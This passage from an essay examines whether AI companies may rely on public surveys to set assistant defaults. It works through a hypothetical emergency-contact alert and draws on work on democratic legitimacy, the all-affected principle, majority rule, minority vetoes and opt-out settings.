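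A group can have the authority to decide even if someone else can reject its decisions. Courts in many countries can strike down laws, for example, but legislatures still have the authority to make them. Those courts, however, apply limits written beforehand, and they are separate from the people who wanted a different law. A company could do something similar by announcing, before it surveys anyone, which results it will reject and why. Coyne allows for something like this, since he doesn't think a rater's discretion has to be unlimited. If a company instead waits to see the answers and then rejects the ones it dislikes, it is only consulting people. OpenAI's study of its Model Spec was a consultation in this sense, which is useful as long as nobody presents it as a vote.

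Companies also decide which products a public decision covers. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, points out that Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-access models. Anthropic confirmed that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it. Even if the public had written the whole constitution, it would have governed only the models Anthropic chose to include.

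Abiri also complains that the constitution ignores Anthropic's own 2023 experiment in public drafting and applies none of its lessons. It is hard to prove that none were applied, since about half the ideas in the public's version were already in Anthropic's, and Anthropic could have learned from the experiment without citing it. But Anthropic had no obligation to use the results, and nobody outside the company could have forced it to.

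Better procedures don't remove this difficulty. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, by the same author, discusses the Oversight Board, a court-like body that Meta created to review its decisions about what people may post. A body that gives reasons and follows its own precedents can make such decisions less arbitrary, but that doesn't justify giving Meta so much power over public speech.

### Who answers for the harm

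Suppose the assistant writes to Ines's brother, and he uses the message to find her. The company says it regrets what happened but was following the public's wishes.

Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", a term he adapts from other philosophers' work on "agency laundering". A company advertises its process as one in which outsiders supply the evidence or make the decision, while it keeps much of the control. Some of the blame then seems to move to the outsiders, although most of it still belongs to the company. In this case, the 800 people who said yes answered one question. They did not write the message, choose the signs of danger that trigger it, or check whether Ines had ever mentioned her brother, and none of them could have stopped the alert.

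The company could remedy this by binding itself to whatever the sample decides, but it could then truthfully say that the decision wasn't its own, and Ines could hold nobody to account except 800 strangers. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Coyne counts it as a reason to leave some decisions with the designers, so that somebody is clearly responsible when a model does harm. The model can't fill the gap either. Dai argues that holding an agent responsible requires a way to penalise it that shapes its later conduct, and it isn't clear what that would be for a language model, apart from changing the model so that it behaves better.

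One worry is that the company keeps too much control, and the other is that it might give up too much. They are easier to reconcile if one party can decide on a rule while another is responsible for carrying it out. A pharmacist doesn't decide what a patient should take, but we still blame her if she hands over an obviously lethal dose. Similarly, a company could accept a public decision that some kind of alert should exist and remain answerable for building it safely, which would include refusing to launch a version it knew would endanger people. The company would keep a veto, but it would have to justify using it on grounds of safety.

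### Should the public decide at all?

Abiri thinks the underlying problem is a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to settle the principles that govern AI. Defenders of Anthropic can reply that someone has to decide and that Anthropic at least decides thoughtfully. Abiri answers that this confuses transparency with legitimacy. When a company publishes its rules and reasons, people can see how it governs them, but they still can't remove it or change the rules.

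Coyne similarly warns that if designers follow their own judgement, an arbitrary few will decide for everyone else. His sources on legitimacy include a 2025 article by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, which presents moral disagreement as a double challenge for AI alignment. A developer needs good reason to think its values are correct (epistemic justification) and the right to apply them to people who reasonably disagree (political legitimacy). If experts proved that the alert saved lives on balance, Ines could accept the proof and still ask who gave the company permission.

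Other philosophers question the demand to democratise AI. Coyne leaves open how far it is justified, and refers readers to Johannes Himmelreich's *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) and to a 2025 paper by Andre Steingrüber and Kevin Baum on possible justifications for democratising alignment. He also thinks companies have a property interest, and perhaps a free-speech interest, in how their products talk, much as a newspaper can choose its house style without a public vote.

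A more general reason to be wary of company polls is that they could weaken the case for laws on privacy and dangerous products if they come to look like a substitute for legislation. Most democracies already have legislatures that can pass such laws, and voters can remove the legislators. Abiri shares this concern and still wants strong democratic control of AI. The remedies he considers are mostly public, such as letting citizens help write the principles, setting up public bodies to interpret them and requiring companies to train their models accordingly.

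Most of these institutions don't exist yet, and the company has to decide about its alert now. Until they exist, asking 1,000 people is better than asking none. Abiri himself describes Anthropic's constitution as a placeholder, and a survey can also be a useful placeholder if the company is willing to be overruled later.

### Survey answers as material for moral reasoning

A company that gives up the claim to authority can still use its survey. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, propose a method that treats public preferences as one input to moral reasoning. It adapts John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. In the adapted method, the public supplies the judgements about cases, and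 policymakers, with expert advice, fit these together with principles.

Their example is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million answers about whom a driverless car should save when it can't save everyone. People preferred to save more lives rather than fewer, the young rather than the old, women rather than men, and people of high social status rather than low.

Policymakers would first check such answers for signs that the wording had swayed people, that the sample was unrepresentative, or that people would act differently from how they answered. In a related study, 76% of participants preferred cars to save the most lives. But on a scale of 1 to 100, they rated their willingness to buy a car at 50 if it protected them and their families and only 19 if it might sacrifice them.

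Next, policymakers compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories. Savulescu and colleagues find that utilitarians, who want the best total outcome, and contractualists, who ask what rules people could agree to, both favour saving the greater number. The public does too, so there is a strong case for letting this preference shape policy. None of the theories they consider supports saving women over men, so policymakers should ignore that preference, however many people hold it. Whether age should count is less clear, and they suggest that perhaps only large age differences should. They give more weight to the public's view as reasonable disagreement among the theories increases.

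The screening was lenient in this case. The participants had chosen to take part, and many were men in their twenties and thirties. Savulescu and colleagues are reassured by the size of the dataset and by finding that age, sex and politics made little difference to the answers. But, as with weighting, this doesn't show that older people who try an online moral puzzle resemble older people who don't.

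To apply the method to the alert, the company would repeat its question in several wordings and find out how many people actually switch on a similar feature when they have the choice. It would then ask whether the 80% support rests on sound reasons. A utilitarian would want to know how many lives the alert saves and how many people it endangers. A Kantian would probably object to using Ines's private messages to override her own decision about her family. The two may well disagree, and Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no rule for handling a widespread preference that some theories support and others reject.

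They also leave the final decision to policymakers, who in a democracy answer at least indirectly to voters. If a company ran the same process, its staff would choose the experts, decide which theories counted and weigh the results. The decision might be much better reasoned than a simple vote, but the process would not settle who has the authority to decide for others.

Savulescu and colleagues explain why driverless cars need a common rule. If owners could program their own cars, most would protect themselves at other people's expense, and everyone would be less safe. But if Ines turns off the alert, other users are just as safe as before, so the company doesn't need anyone with the authority to choose for all of them.

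For rules that must be the same for everyone, a company could follow Gabriel's suggestion and ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society, which Rawls called a veil of ignorance. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, would rule out actions that benefit nobody and might insist on opportunities for human control. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

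Behind the veil, you wouldn't know whether you were a lonely user with a kind brother or one of the 50,000 hiding from the person listed in their phone. You would have good reason to reject an alert that nobody could refuse, even if you knew 80% of users liked it. The exercise gives weight to how badly a rule could turn out for each person, which a count of yes answers leaves out. But the agreement is only hypothetical, so Enoch's point about having a say still applies. Gabriel himself thinks AI that makes national or international decisions may need people's active endorsement, for example by voting, as well as principles they could accept.

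## Whose opinions must be sampled before they count as the views of those affected?

Suppose the company with the emergency alert drew all 1,000 respondents from its own users. Ines's brother has never used the assistant, so the company couldn't have picked him. But he would get the message at two in the morning saying his sister may be in danger. He might be ill himself or hundreds of miles away, and if she died after he slept through the message, he would have to live with having missed it.

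The company could also have asked people in his position. If 55% of them were willing to receive such messages, and their answers were unrelated to the users' answers, both people would be willing in only 44% of pairs (0.8 × 0.55). Even if the 80% figure is accurate for users, it doesn't measure the recipients' views.

### Everyone a decision might affect

In political theory, the all-affected principle is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in making it. The principle is meant to settle who belongs in the electorate. Lagerspetz (2015) explains in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* that people can't settle this by voting, because they would first have to decide who could take part in that vote, and so on without end. For the same reason, a company can't use a survey to determine whom to survey.

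A developer could survey an existing group, such as a nation or its own customers. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, objects that if democracy takes the existing group for granted, nobody could have campaigned for women's votes in the name of democracy. The objection applies to products too. If employers use an assistant to sort job applications, a survey of its users would include the employers but leave out the applicants.

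The all-affected principle has its own difficulty because who is affected depends on what people decide. Lagerspetz sets out this argument from Goodin's 2007 article. Suppose one option would change only A's situation and the other only B's. If only the people actually affected may take part, we have to know the outcome before we know who should have chosen it. The alert raises the same problem. Writing to emergency contacts affects the contacts, while calling an ambulance affects the crew and perhaps another patient who has to wait longer.

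Goodin's solution is to include everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. If the agenda were fixed, whoever wrote the list of options would also be choosing the electorate. But a dollar or an hour spent on one thing could always have gone to something else, so almost any decision could affect almost anyone. Goodin accepted this in 2007 and concluded that, ideally, nearly everyone on earth would vote on nearly every question, and that if this is impractical we should look for the best approximation.

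That doesn't much help a company with a budget for 1,000 interviews. Lagerspetz points out that we can't even tell from the principle which approximation is closest. The reasons against asking the whole world may also apply to asking a whole country, so the largest group the company can afford to sample isn't automatically the second-best choice.

Goodin thinks it does no harm to include too many people, because those with nothing at stake will vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects 1,000 people, on which a million unaffected people may also vote. In real life, he says, many of the million would vote from prejudice or from a wish to control how others live. Even if they all voted at random, as Goodin assumes, their votes could still decide the outcome. The gap between the two sides among a million random votes has a standard deviation of 1,000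 votes, so if the affected people split 600 to 400, their majority would win only about 58% of the time.

A national survey could show majority support for the alert even if most of the assistant's users object to it. Suppose that only 100 of the 1,000 respondents use the assistant, and that 70 of those object to the alert. If 720 of the other 900 like the idea, the company will report 75% support.

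### Counting only people under the rule

A narrower version, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to people who are subject to the authority making the decision. Olympe de Gouges appealed to it during the French Revolution when she argued that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should also be able to sit in the legislature. An AI company's account-holders come closest to being subject to its rules, and the company has a list of them.

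Being subject to a rule is different from being affected by it. Lagerspetz remarks that, as a middle-aged academic with little property, he can neither obey nor disobey many of Finland's laws. Likewise, a user with no emergency contact is subject to the alert rule but will never be affected by it, whereas the brother could be greatly affected even though he isn't subject to it.

The narrower principle is easier to apply, but it suits AI badly because account-holders are the people best able to protect themselves. For example, an employer can change a setting or close its account, but a job applicant can't do either.

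A more workable version might include outsiders only when the effect on them is serious. Lagerspetz, a critic of the principle, thinks its most plausible form covers people whose interests a decision is likely to affect significantly, and that only harms can create a right to take part. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) ties inclusion to people's essential interests in developing themselves and running their own lives. Both accounts still require someone to decide which effects are serious, but on either one the brother has a reasonable claim to be heard, while a stranger who merely dislikes the idea of other people's assistants sending alerts does not.

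### Whom an assistant's defaults reach

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, describe a hospital compliance lead who asks an assistant for a quick board briefing about a contractor who may have leaked a spreadsheet. The patients, the compliance staff, the board and the contractor all have something at stake, but only the compliance lead is using the assistant. A survey of users would include people like the compliance lead but could easily miss people like the contractor, whose reputation may depend on how cautiously the assistant words an accusation.

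The usual ways of collecting opinions leave out different people:

| People a default reaches | General-population survey | User survey | Rater pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Few, if the product is specialised | Yes | Only those who do rating work |
| People whom users discuss or act upon | Yes, but seldom asked in that role | Only if they are also users | A few, seldom asked in that role |
| Workers whose jobs change | A handful from any one occupation | Only those who use the product | Very few |
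| Children | Usually too young | Usually too young | Too young |
| People in other countries where the model is sold | No, if the survey is national | Only if the company samples users there | Only where the developer recruits |
| People not yet born | No | No | No |

Workers who could lose business to an AI are a hard case for the all-affected principle. If an assistant translates contracts by default instead of suggesting a professional, translators may lose work. But we don't usually give a shopkeeper a vote on whether a rival may open across the street, even if the rival will ruin him. Translators may have a stronger claim to government help than to a say in how well the assistant translates.

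For children, Goodin suggests guardians, who must know the child's interests and be willing to act on them even when their own interests differ. Parents usually meet both conditions, so a company could ask them about bedtime reminders or homework help. They are less suitable when the question is whether the assistant should alert a 15-year-old's emergency contact, because the contact will often be a parent. A father who says yes may be thinking of what he would want to know, and his daughter may have confided in the assistant because she couldn't talk to him.

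Goodin would also have guardians speak for future generations, although it is harder to know what those people will want. Lagerspetz replies that this might improve our decisions but wouldn't let the unborn take part, since they can't authorise anyone to speak for them. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that leaving out people who live several generations from now doesn't breach the principle, because we can't affect them.

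AI defaults may matter sooner than that, because they could influence the values people hold later. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of a society in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant holds an estimate of its user's values, which it updates at every step:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (user's current values − old estimate)

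If λ is 0.1, the estimate closes a tenth of the gap at each step. When the user's values change at a steady rate, the estimate stays ten steps behind. The assistant also pulls the user towards its out-of-date estimate, so strong alignment to past values can stop people adapting when circumstances change. Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in. They showed it only in equations and simulations, but a company that bases a default on one survey and never repeats it has in effect set λ to zero.

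### When a different population gives a different answer

A company that surveys only Americans may misjudge what people elsewhere want from its product. For everyday requests, though, where people live may matter less than expected.

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had picked three answers to differ in the values they expressed, and the fourth was the ordinary answer of Llama, Meta's language model. They focused on two contrasts that account for much of the variation in an international survey of values: traditional or religious values versus secular ones, and an emphasis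 on security versus self-expression.

People within each country differed widely on both, but differences between the countries were small. For requests like these, a company that has already sampled Americans well may learn little about the average preference by adding Italians. This finding may not apply to the alert, because the alert involves family and mental illness and none of the five countries is in Africa or East Asia.

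Zhang and colleagues also collected answers to the same requests from 21 language models. In English, the models' answers fitted only 41% of people's preferences. The other 59% were for answers more traditional, or more focused on security, than any model gave.

This causes a problem for rater pools that recruiting more raters won't fix. Raters choose among answers that a model has written, usually no more than four. A religious rater who would like a grieving user to hear something about faith can't choose that answer if the model hasn't written it. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the normal way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time, averaged across models. When they asked a model for four answers representing diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

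The pools can also be very small. Zhang and colleagues report that 115 people produced the 169,352 comparisons in an early Anthropic dataset, and that 28 of them produced most of it. Their new dataset has 3,603 raters in five countries, including a group of 2,215 balanced on age, gender and ethnicity.

The clearest comparison of users with non-users comes from Anthropic's survey of Americans:

| | Use AI daily at work | Don't use AI |
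|---|---|---|
| Worried about job loss | 54% | 70% |
| Worried about depending on AI to think | 46% | 62% |

In the second row, non-users are people who never use AI at work. Using AI may reassure people by showing them its limits, or people who were already relaxed about it may have been more likely to take it up. Either way, a company that asked only its keenest users would underestimate how common both fears are in the whole population by about 10 percentage points.

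On other questions the choice hardly matters. About 6% of Americans used AI every day both for work and in their personal lives, and they were disproportionately young, male, urban and college-educated. Of these heavy users, 74% wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of Americans overall. But they were much less likely than the public to want AI development slowed or stopped. A company can't know whether the choice matters for the alert without asking both users and non-users.

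### Should everyone's answer count the same?

After choosing a population, the company has to decide whether a person who has a lot to lose should count for more than one who barely cares. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that a person's say should grow in proportion to how much the decision affects her. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each person wants a different proposal that matters enormously to her, while the other two oppose it but have little at stake. With equal votes, every proposal loses by two to one, so each person loses on the issue she cares about most. All three proposals pass if votes are weighted by stakes.

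Angell and Huseby draw on Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, who think "one person, one vote" seems fair because we imagine everyone has about the same at stake. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes can let people who hardly care outvote those with the most to lose. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would also adjust the weight of each person's vote for how well off they are, but Angell and Huseby reject this adjustment.

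Weighting the alert survey in this way would be hard. The 40 million users in favour outnumber the 10 million against by 30 million. To reverse that result, each of the 50,000 users hiding from their listed contact would need about 600 times the weight of an ordinary user. That might be reasonable for someone whose life is in danger, but an alert could also save the lives of some of the 40 million. To set the weights, the company would need to know how many users are at risk on each side and how likely the alert is to help or harm them. It would then have most of what it needs to judge the alert directly.

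Goodin and Ana Tanasoca have proposed giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them, so that people can show what matters to them. A company could give each respondent 100 points to spread over 20 questions, an average of 5 per question. Someone hiding from her brother could put all 100 on the alert. This would help a fairly large minority with strong feelings, but it can't protect a very small one, because 20 times the average weight is still far short of 600. It also penalises anyone with a great deal at stake on several questions, because she has to ration her points. Angell and Huseby reject the scheme and think a person's say on one decision shouldn't depend on her say on others.

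One objection to Angell and Huseby's view is that the rich would get more votes because they own more. A business with 10,000 accounts might tell an AI company that it has more at stake than any single user. Angell and Huseby answer that the amount of money involved doesn't measure the strength of an interest. A few poor people who would lose a site important to their way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire with an investment there. Angell and Huseby would also give extra importance to the interests of people who have little control over their lives, a group that would often include the users in hiding.

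### Asking the people most exposed

Instead of giving the people in danger extra votes, the company could ask them how the alert might hurt them.

Suppose the phone fills in the emergency contact automatically from an old family plan, so some users don't know whom the assistant would write to. Perhaps one in ten people hiding from a relative would spot this problem. If the company talks to 30 such people, the chance that at least one raises it is about 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰). If it asks 1,000 users at random, of whom one in a thousand is in hiding, the chance that someone in hiding raises it is only about 10%, even if the questionnaire has a space for comments. Former stroke patients contributed this kind of knowledge when they improved a research leaflet in the study that Largent and colleagues describe.

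A small panel of this sort is a better source when the harm falls on a few people, when those people know things others don't, and when one good objection is enough to change the design. It can't show how common a problem is. The company would probably recruit through shelters and charities, and so miss people who never sought help.

It would also need to consider who else is exposed. Thirty people in hiding might reject every version of the alert, while 30 people whom a relative reached in time might want it switched on for everybody. Inviting only one group would decide the answer in advance, so the company should talk to both of these and to some emergency contacts, including a few who received bad news and could do nothing about it.

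### Questions written somewhere else

Surveying more countries doesn't help much if the questions make sense in only one of them. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI, and also examined a pilot survey its authors ran in six countries. It found that such surveys tend to build in Western assumptions about ethics and social values. Thirty-eight of the papers reported no feedback from participants at the design stage, and 11 had no author from the countries they studied. Fourteen claimed a representative sample, but they used "representative" inconsistently.

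Poor design can distort even a simple fact about a minority. Tahaei and colleagues cite British surveys described as nationally representative, one of which put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% and another at 6%. Results for the white majority didn't vary like this. Researchers should be at least as careful with questions about family and despair as with questions about smoking.

The alert question assumes that a person in trouble has one obvious contact, whom she chose herself. In some places, people would expect the assistant to contact the head of the household. Where attempting suicide is a crime, the user could be imprisoned if the message reaches the police. A good translation won't reveal either problem. Local researchers might notice them, and so might a dozen respondents who try out the question and explain what they think it means. Tahaei and colleagues want researchers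 to go further and write surveys with the communities they study.

*The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) argues that surveys are too weak and that everyone AI affects has a right to help shape and govern it. It places optional user surveys on the lowest of four levels of participation and proposes local AI councils and public audits, among other measures. These would give people more influence than a questionnaire does, but a council's founders would still have to decide whom to include.

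A company can fairly reply that it can't ask everyone about every default, and that a survey of 1,000 users is still informative about users. But it shouldn't describe their answers as the views of "the public" or "those affected". With each result it publishes, it could state briefly that it surveyed 1,000 adult users in one country, in English, and did not ask emergency contacts, anyone under 18 or users abroad. It could also say why it stopped there and when it will ask again. This wouldn't give Ines's brother a say, but he could see that nobody had asked people like him and tell the company what it had missed.

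## What is owed to people who disagree with the sampled majority?

Suppose the company samples the right people and 80% of them still want the alert, which means ten million users would have said no. Step 4 of the company's argument is that it may apply the majority's answer to those users too. A better survey can't justify this step, because the survey already measures accurately how many people disagree.

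Majority rule is only one way to treat people equally, though it is usually defended on the grounds that everyone's answer counts once. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, describes lottery voting, in which everyone votes and one ballot, drawn at random, decides the outcome. Every vote has the same chance of deciding, and a group with a fifth of the votes would win about a fifth of the time. Saunders concludes that democracy, political equality and majority rule are separate ideas, and that moving from one to another requires a further argument. A company would be reckless to draw lots over an alert that might save a life, because it matters that the answer is good, but a headcount doesn't guarantee a good answer either.

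### Losing some votes and losing all of them

Majority rule is easier to defend to people who lose a vote if they can expect to win others. Coyne, citing the philosopher Niko Kolodny, observes that many people think even the losers have reason to comply, particularly when votes cover a range of issues and everyone has other chances to be in the majority. Amar (1984) finds majority rule especially appealing as a fair procedure "where true pluralism prevails", presumably because alliances then shift and nobody is permanently in the minority.

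Suppose again that the company settles 100 questions by survey, each splitting 80 to 20. If people's opinions on different questions are unrelated, more than 99% of users will get their way at least 70 times. If the same fifth is in the minority every time, the published percentages will be identical, but 40 million users will get their way on all 100 questions and 10 million on none.

The company can tell these situations apart only by asking the same people several questions. If people's opinions on 20 such questions were unrelated, two or three respondents in 1,000 would be in the minority ten times or more. If the company instead finds 80 in 1,000, its defaults are repeatedly failing the same kind of person. Anthropic collected suitable data for this in its 2023 experiment, since each participant voted on at least 30 statements.

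Philosophers disagree about what complaint a permanent minority has. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, imagine a society where 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 Black voters repeatedly vote on white supremacy, each group as a bloc. Every vote counts equally, but each Black voter obviously has a complaint.

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh thinks the complaint is about power. He argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) that members of a persistent minority lack "the power of numbers". A member of the majority has this power because he can expect others to vote for what he wants, even though he doesn't control them. Abizadeh concludes that equality sometimes requires institutions that depart from majority rule, such as federalism.

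Ingham and Kolodny reply that if one white voter voted the other way, the others would still vote as before and he would lose, just as each Black voter does. We could find a difference in power between them only by supposing that whatever changed his mind had also changed the minds of white voters generally. Ingham and Kolodny compare the white voter to Jones, who prays for rain only on mornings when the forecast predicts it. Rain usually follows his prayers, but he has no power over the weather.

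They also describe five voters, one of whom usually loses by four to one. Sometimes two of the others join her, and her vote then decides the result. Abizadeh scores a vote for the winning side as 1 in a majority of three, 3/4 in a majority of four and 3/5 in a majority of five. If the two join her more than 3 times in 23, she has more power by this measure than a firm member of the usual majority, even though she loses most of the time.

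Ingham and Kolodny list other possible complaints without choosing between them: that the minority's preferences go unsatisfied vote after vote, that the resulting policies oppress its members, or that it has too little power as a group. These carry over to AI better than the complaint about individual voting power, because users whom the company didn't survey had no vote in the first place. Users who care strongly about privacy might lose on the alert, on what the assistant remembers and on whether staff can read their chats. They could fairly say that the company keeps disregarding their preferences.

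The few people whom the alert endangers have a more serious complaint, and it would be just as serious if they had never lost on another question. Getting the tone of voice she likes doesn't make up for a message to a brother Ines is afraid of. The argument that people win some votes and lose others therefore works best for questions where the losses are small enough for other wins to offset them.

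It is also unclear which minorities deserve special treatment. Abizadeh has in mind groups that share a social position, such as a language or ethnicity, and denies that equality requires compensating libertarians or Bolsheviks for being outnumbered. Ingham and Kolodny think his argument can't exclude them. Amar holds that ordinary electoral rules have denied libertarians and socialists fair representation, and likes lottery voting partly because it reduces the need for judges to decide which minorities deserve protection. Users who care about privacy are more like libertarians than like an ethnic group, and a company that breaks down its survey results only by age, sex and region may not notice them.

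### Three reasons to rule an option out

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) develops a mathematical theory of "collective consent". Each person ranks the options and says which ones she finds acceptable. A rule then turns these answers into a set of options that have society's consent. The set may include all, some or none of the options, and somebody later chooses from it. The theory gives three reasons for leaving an option out: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option is available.

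To make sure of enough support, Dong and colleagues propose an approval threshold. An option passes if:

number of people who approve ≥ α × n

n is the number of people and α is the share who must approve an option, which might be 40% for one subject and 90% for another. A proof shows that only threshold rules meet four conditions together: they judge each option independently, ignore who gave which answer, treat two options alike if each person values them equally, and never reject an option because it has gained an approval.

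A threshold can't distinguish 20 scattered people with mild objections from 20 people who all put the same option at the bottom. To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt a voting rule that Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981. Their version, the disapproval veto core, consists of every option that no group can block. A group S can block an option if none of its members approves of it and:

share of all options that everyone in S prefers to it > 1 − |S|/n

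Here |S| is the number of people in the group. A larger group can block more options because its members need to agree on fewer alternatives they all prefer. Moulin showed that a rule that gives groups blocking power in proportion to their size can't give them more than this without sometimes leaving no options.

For the third reason, an option that everyone accepts counts as clearly better than one that somebody rejects. To compare any two options A and B, Dong and colleagues count the people who accept A but not B, and add those who accept neither but prefer A. A beats or ties with B if this count is at least as high as the count with A and B swapped. They keep only the options that can reach every other option through a chain of such wins and ties, a set they call the disapproval Smith set.

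### A hundred people and ten behaviours

Suppose 100 people consider ten things the assistant could do when a user seems to be in danger. Twenty of them agree completely with each other. They rank sending the user's contact a transcript last and alerting the contact without warning the user second from last, and they disapprove of both. The other 80 approve of both, so both options pass a simple majority threshold.

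Under the veto rule, the 20 can block an option if they prefer more than 80% (1 − 20/100) of the list to it. They prefer nine of the ten options to sending a transcript, so they can block it. They prefer eight to the unannounced alert, which is exactly 80%, so they can't block that. If one more person joins them, the threshold falls to 79%, and the 21 can block both. They couldn't block their third-lowest option, because they prefer only 70% of the list to it. They also couldn't block the unannounced alert if they approved of it, even grudgingly, however low they ranked it.

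The length of the list matters as much as the size of the minority. The company in the original example asked only whether to send an alert. With two options, a group can prefer at most half the list to the alert, so only a group of more than half the people can block it, and the rule protects no minority. A group of 20% can't block anything unless the list has at least six options. Whoever writes the list could also weaken the objectors by padding it with similar options. If nine of the ten options were slightly different alerts, 21 people could block two of them, leaving seven.

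The veto rule can also pass an option that almost nobody approves of, if its opponents don't agree on what would be better. Dong and colleagues therefore suggest a compromise, the approval-weighted veto core, which compares the objectors with the option's supporters instead of with everyone. A group that disapproves of an option can block it if:

|S| / number of people who approve > 1 − share of options that everyone in S prefers to it

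With 20 objectors and 80 supporters, the left-hand side is 20/80, or 0.25. The right-hand side for the unannounced alert is 0.2, so the 20 objectors are enough to block it. An option that fewer than half of people approve of can never pass, because its opponents outnumber its supporters and the left-hand side is above 1.

Under the compromise, the approval-weighted rule, a new objector can also never unblock an option. Under the original veto rule, this can happen. With ten options, 11 people out of 109 can block the option they all rank last. If a 110th person joins who also disapproves of it but ranks something else last, the 11 make up exactly 10% of the group, which isn't enough to block it.

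### The rules on real and artificial data

Dong and colleagues tried the rules on five datasets. One consisted of prompts from CoVal, OpenAI's collection of ranked AI answers, where raters could also mark answers as unacceptable. Another came from surveys at real elections. They also used people's priorities for allocating kidneys, moral preferences about driverless cars from the Moral Machine, and 600 artificial elections. Both of the simpler rules often failed by the standard of the other:

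| Data | Cases | Majority threshold passed an option a minority should have been able to block | Veto rule passed an option that fewer than half approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidneys | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Driverless cars | 60 | 0 | 60 |

In the artificial elections, the majority threshold failed minorities in 115 cases. The approval-weighted rule did not fail them on any dataset, but it could keep an option even when a clearly better one was available. For 175 of the CoVal prompts, at least one answer was acceptable to everybody. On at least 132 of these prompts, each of the three rules also let through answers that somebody had rejected. Narrowing the results to the Smith set afterwards solves this, but it leaves far fewer options, often close to one in the kidney data.

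The experiments show that these failures are common, at least in data like this. They can't show that the three reasons are the right ones, since Dong and colleagues defined each failure by the principle it breaks. In the kidney and driverless-car data, the researchers inferred each person's approvals from numerical weights, so nobody had actually accepted or rejected the options. Because each CoVal prompt had only four answers, the veto rule protected only groups with more than a quarter of the raters, and the 50 failures found there exclude any cases where the majority overrode a smaller group.

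### When the voters are a sample

The definitions count the people who vote, so if those people are a sample, chance can decide whether a minority has a veto. Suppose 21% of all users form a united group like the one in the example, and the company draws 100 people at random. The sample will include the 21 objectors needed to block the unannounced alert only slightly more than half the time. In a sample of 1,000, blocking it would take 201 objectors, and about a quarter of samples would still have too few. The company would then announce that the alert had passed, although a vote of all users would have blocked it.

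Unanimity depends even more on the sample. An option that 2% of people find unacceptable would be acceptable to everyone in a random group of 12 about 78% of the time, but almost never in a random group of 1,000. A company could therefore find answers acceptable to everyone it surveyed by asking very few people.

Even a perfect sample can leave a small minority with too few votes to block anything. With ten options, a group needs more than 10% of the votes, which is over 5 million of the company's 50 million users. The 50,000 users hiding from their emergency contact are only a hundredth of that number, even if the company asks every one of them. If a sample did include one of them, a developer might discard her unusual answers as unreliable. Coyne uses the term "majoritarian collapse" for training that fails to take minority preferences into account when it should, and thinks removing unusual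 raters can contribute to it.

Proportional vetoes therefore help large minorities who share strong objections. The users in hiding need a protection that doesn't depend on how many of them there are, such as a fixed rule that the assistant never writes to anyone a user has said she fears.

### Letting people change the default

The company can often let people who disagree with the majority choose for themselves. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that people's preferences should shape AI systems at every stage, including how the systems behave once in use. A settings menu is a simple way to do this for each person. If Ines can turn off the alert, the company no longer needs step 4 to justify imposing the majority's answer on her.

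How much a setting helps depends on how many people know about it, and many keep whatever default they are given, as the research on organ donation found. Suppose that 40 million of the company's users live in a country where 90% want the alert, and 10 million in another where only 40% do. Overall support is still 80%. The company could do any of the following:

| Arrangement | Users with a setting they wouldn't have chosen |
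|---|---|
| Alert on for everyone, with no way to turn it off | 10 million |
| Alert on for everyone, and 30% of objectors turn it off | 7 million |
| On in the first country and off in the second, with no way to change it | 8 million |
| On in the first and off in the second, and 30% of those who disagree change it | 5.6 million |
| Ask each user | Only people who misread the question or later change their minds |

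Several defaults help here because the two countries have different majorities. If the company divided users by age instead, and most people in every age group wanted the alert, every group would get the same default and nobody would be better off. The company also needs groups it can identify without prying. It probably knows a user's country, but it would have to read her conversations to guess how she gets on with her family.

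Asking each user works best, but people would mostly learn to click through a sign-up form with 100 questions. The company should ask only about matters that are serious, hard to undo and likely to divide people. The alert meets all three conditions, but a single default is enough for the formal tone.

Settings create more work for people who are often in the minority. Someone who disagrees with the majority about 100 defaults has to find and change 100 settings, while a typical user changes none. The company could reduce this work by offering ready-made profiles, such as one that switches off every feature that shares information with others. But even a well-designed setting does little to protect a woman whose brother controls her phone, because he can turn the alert back on.

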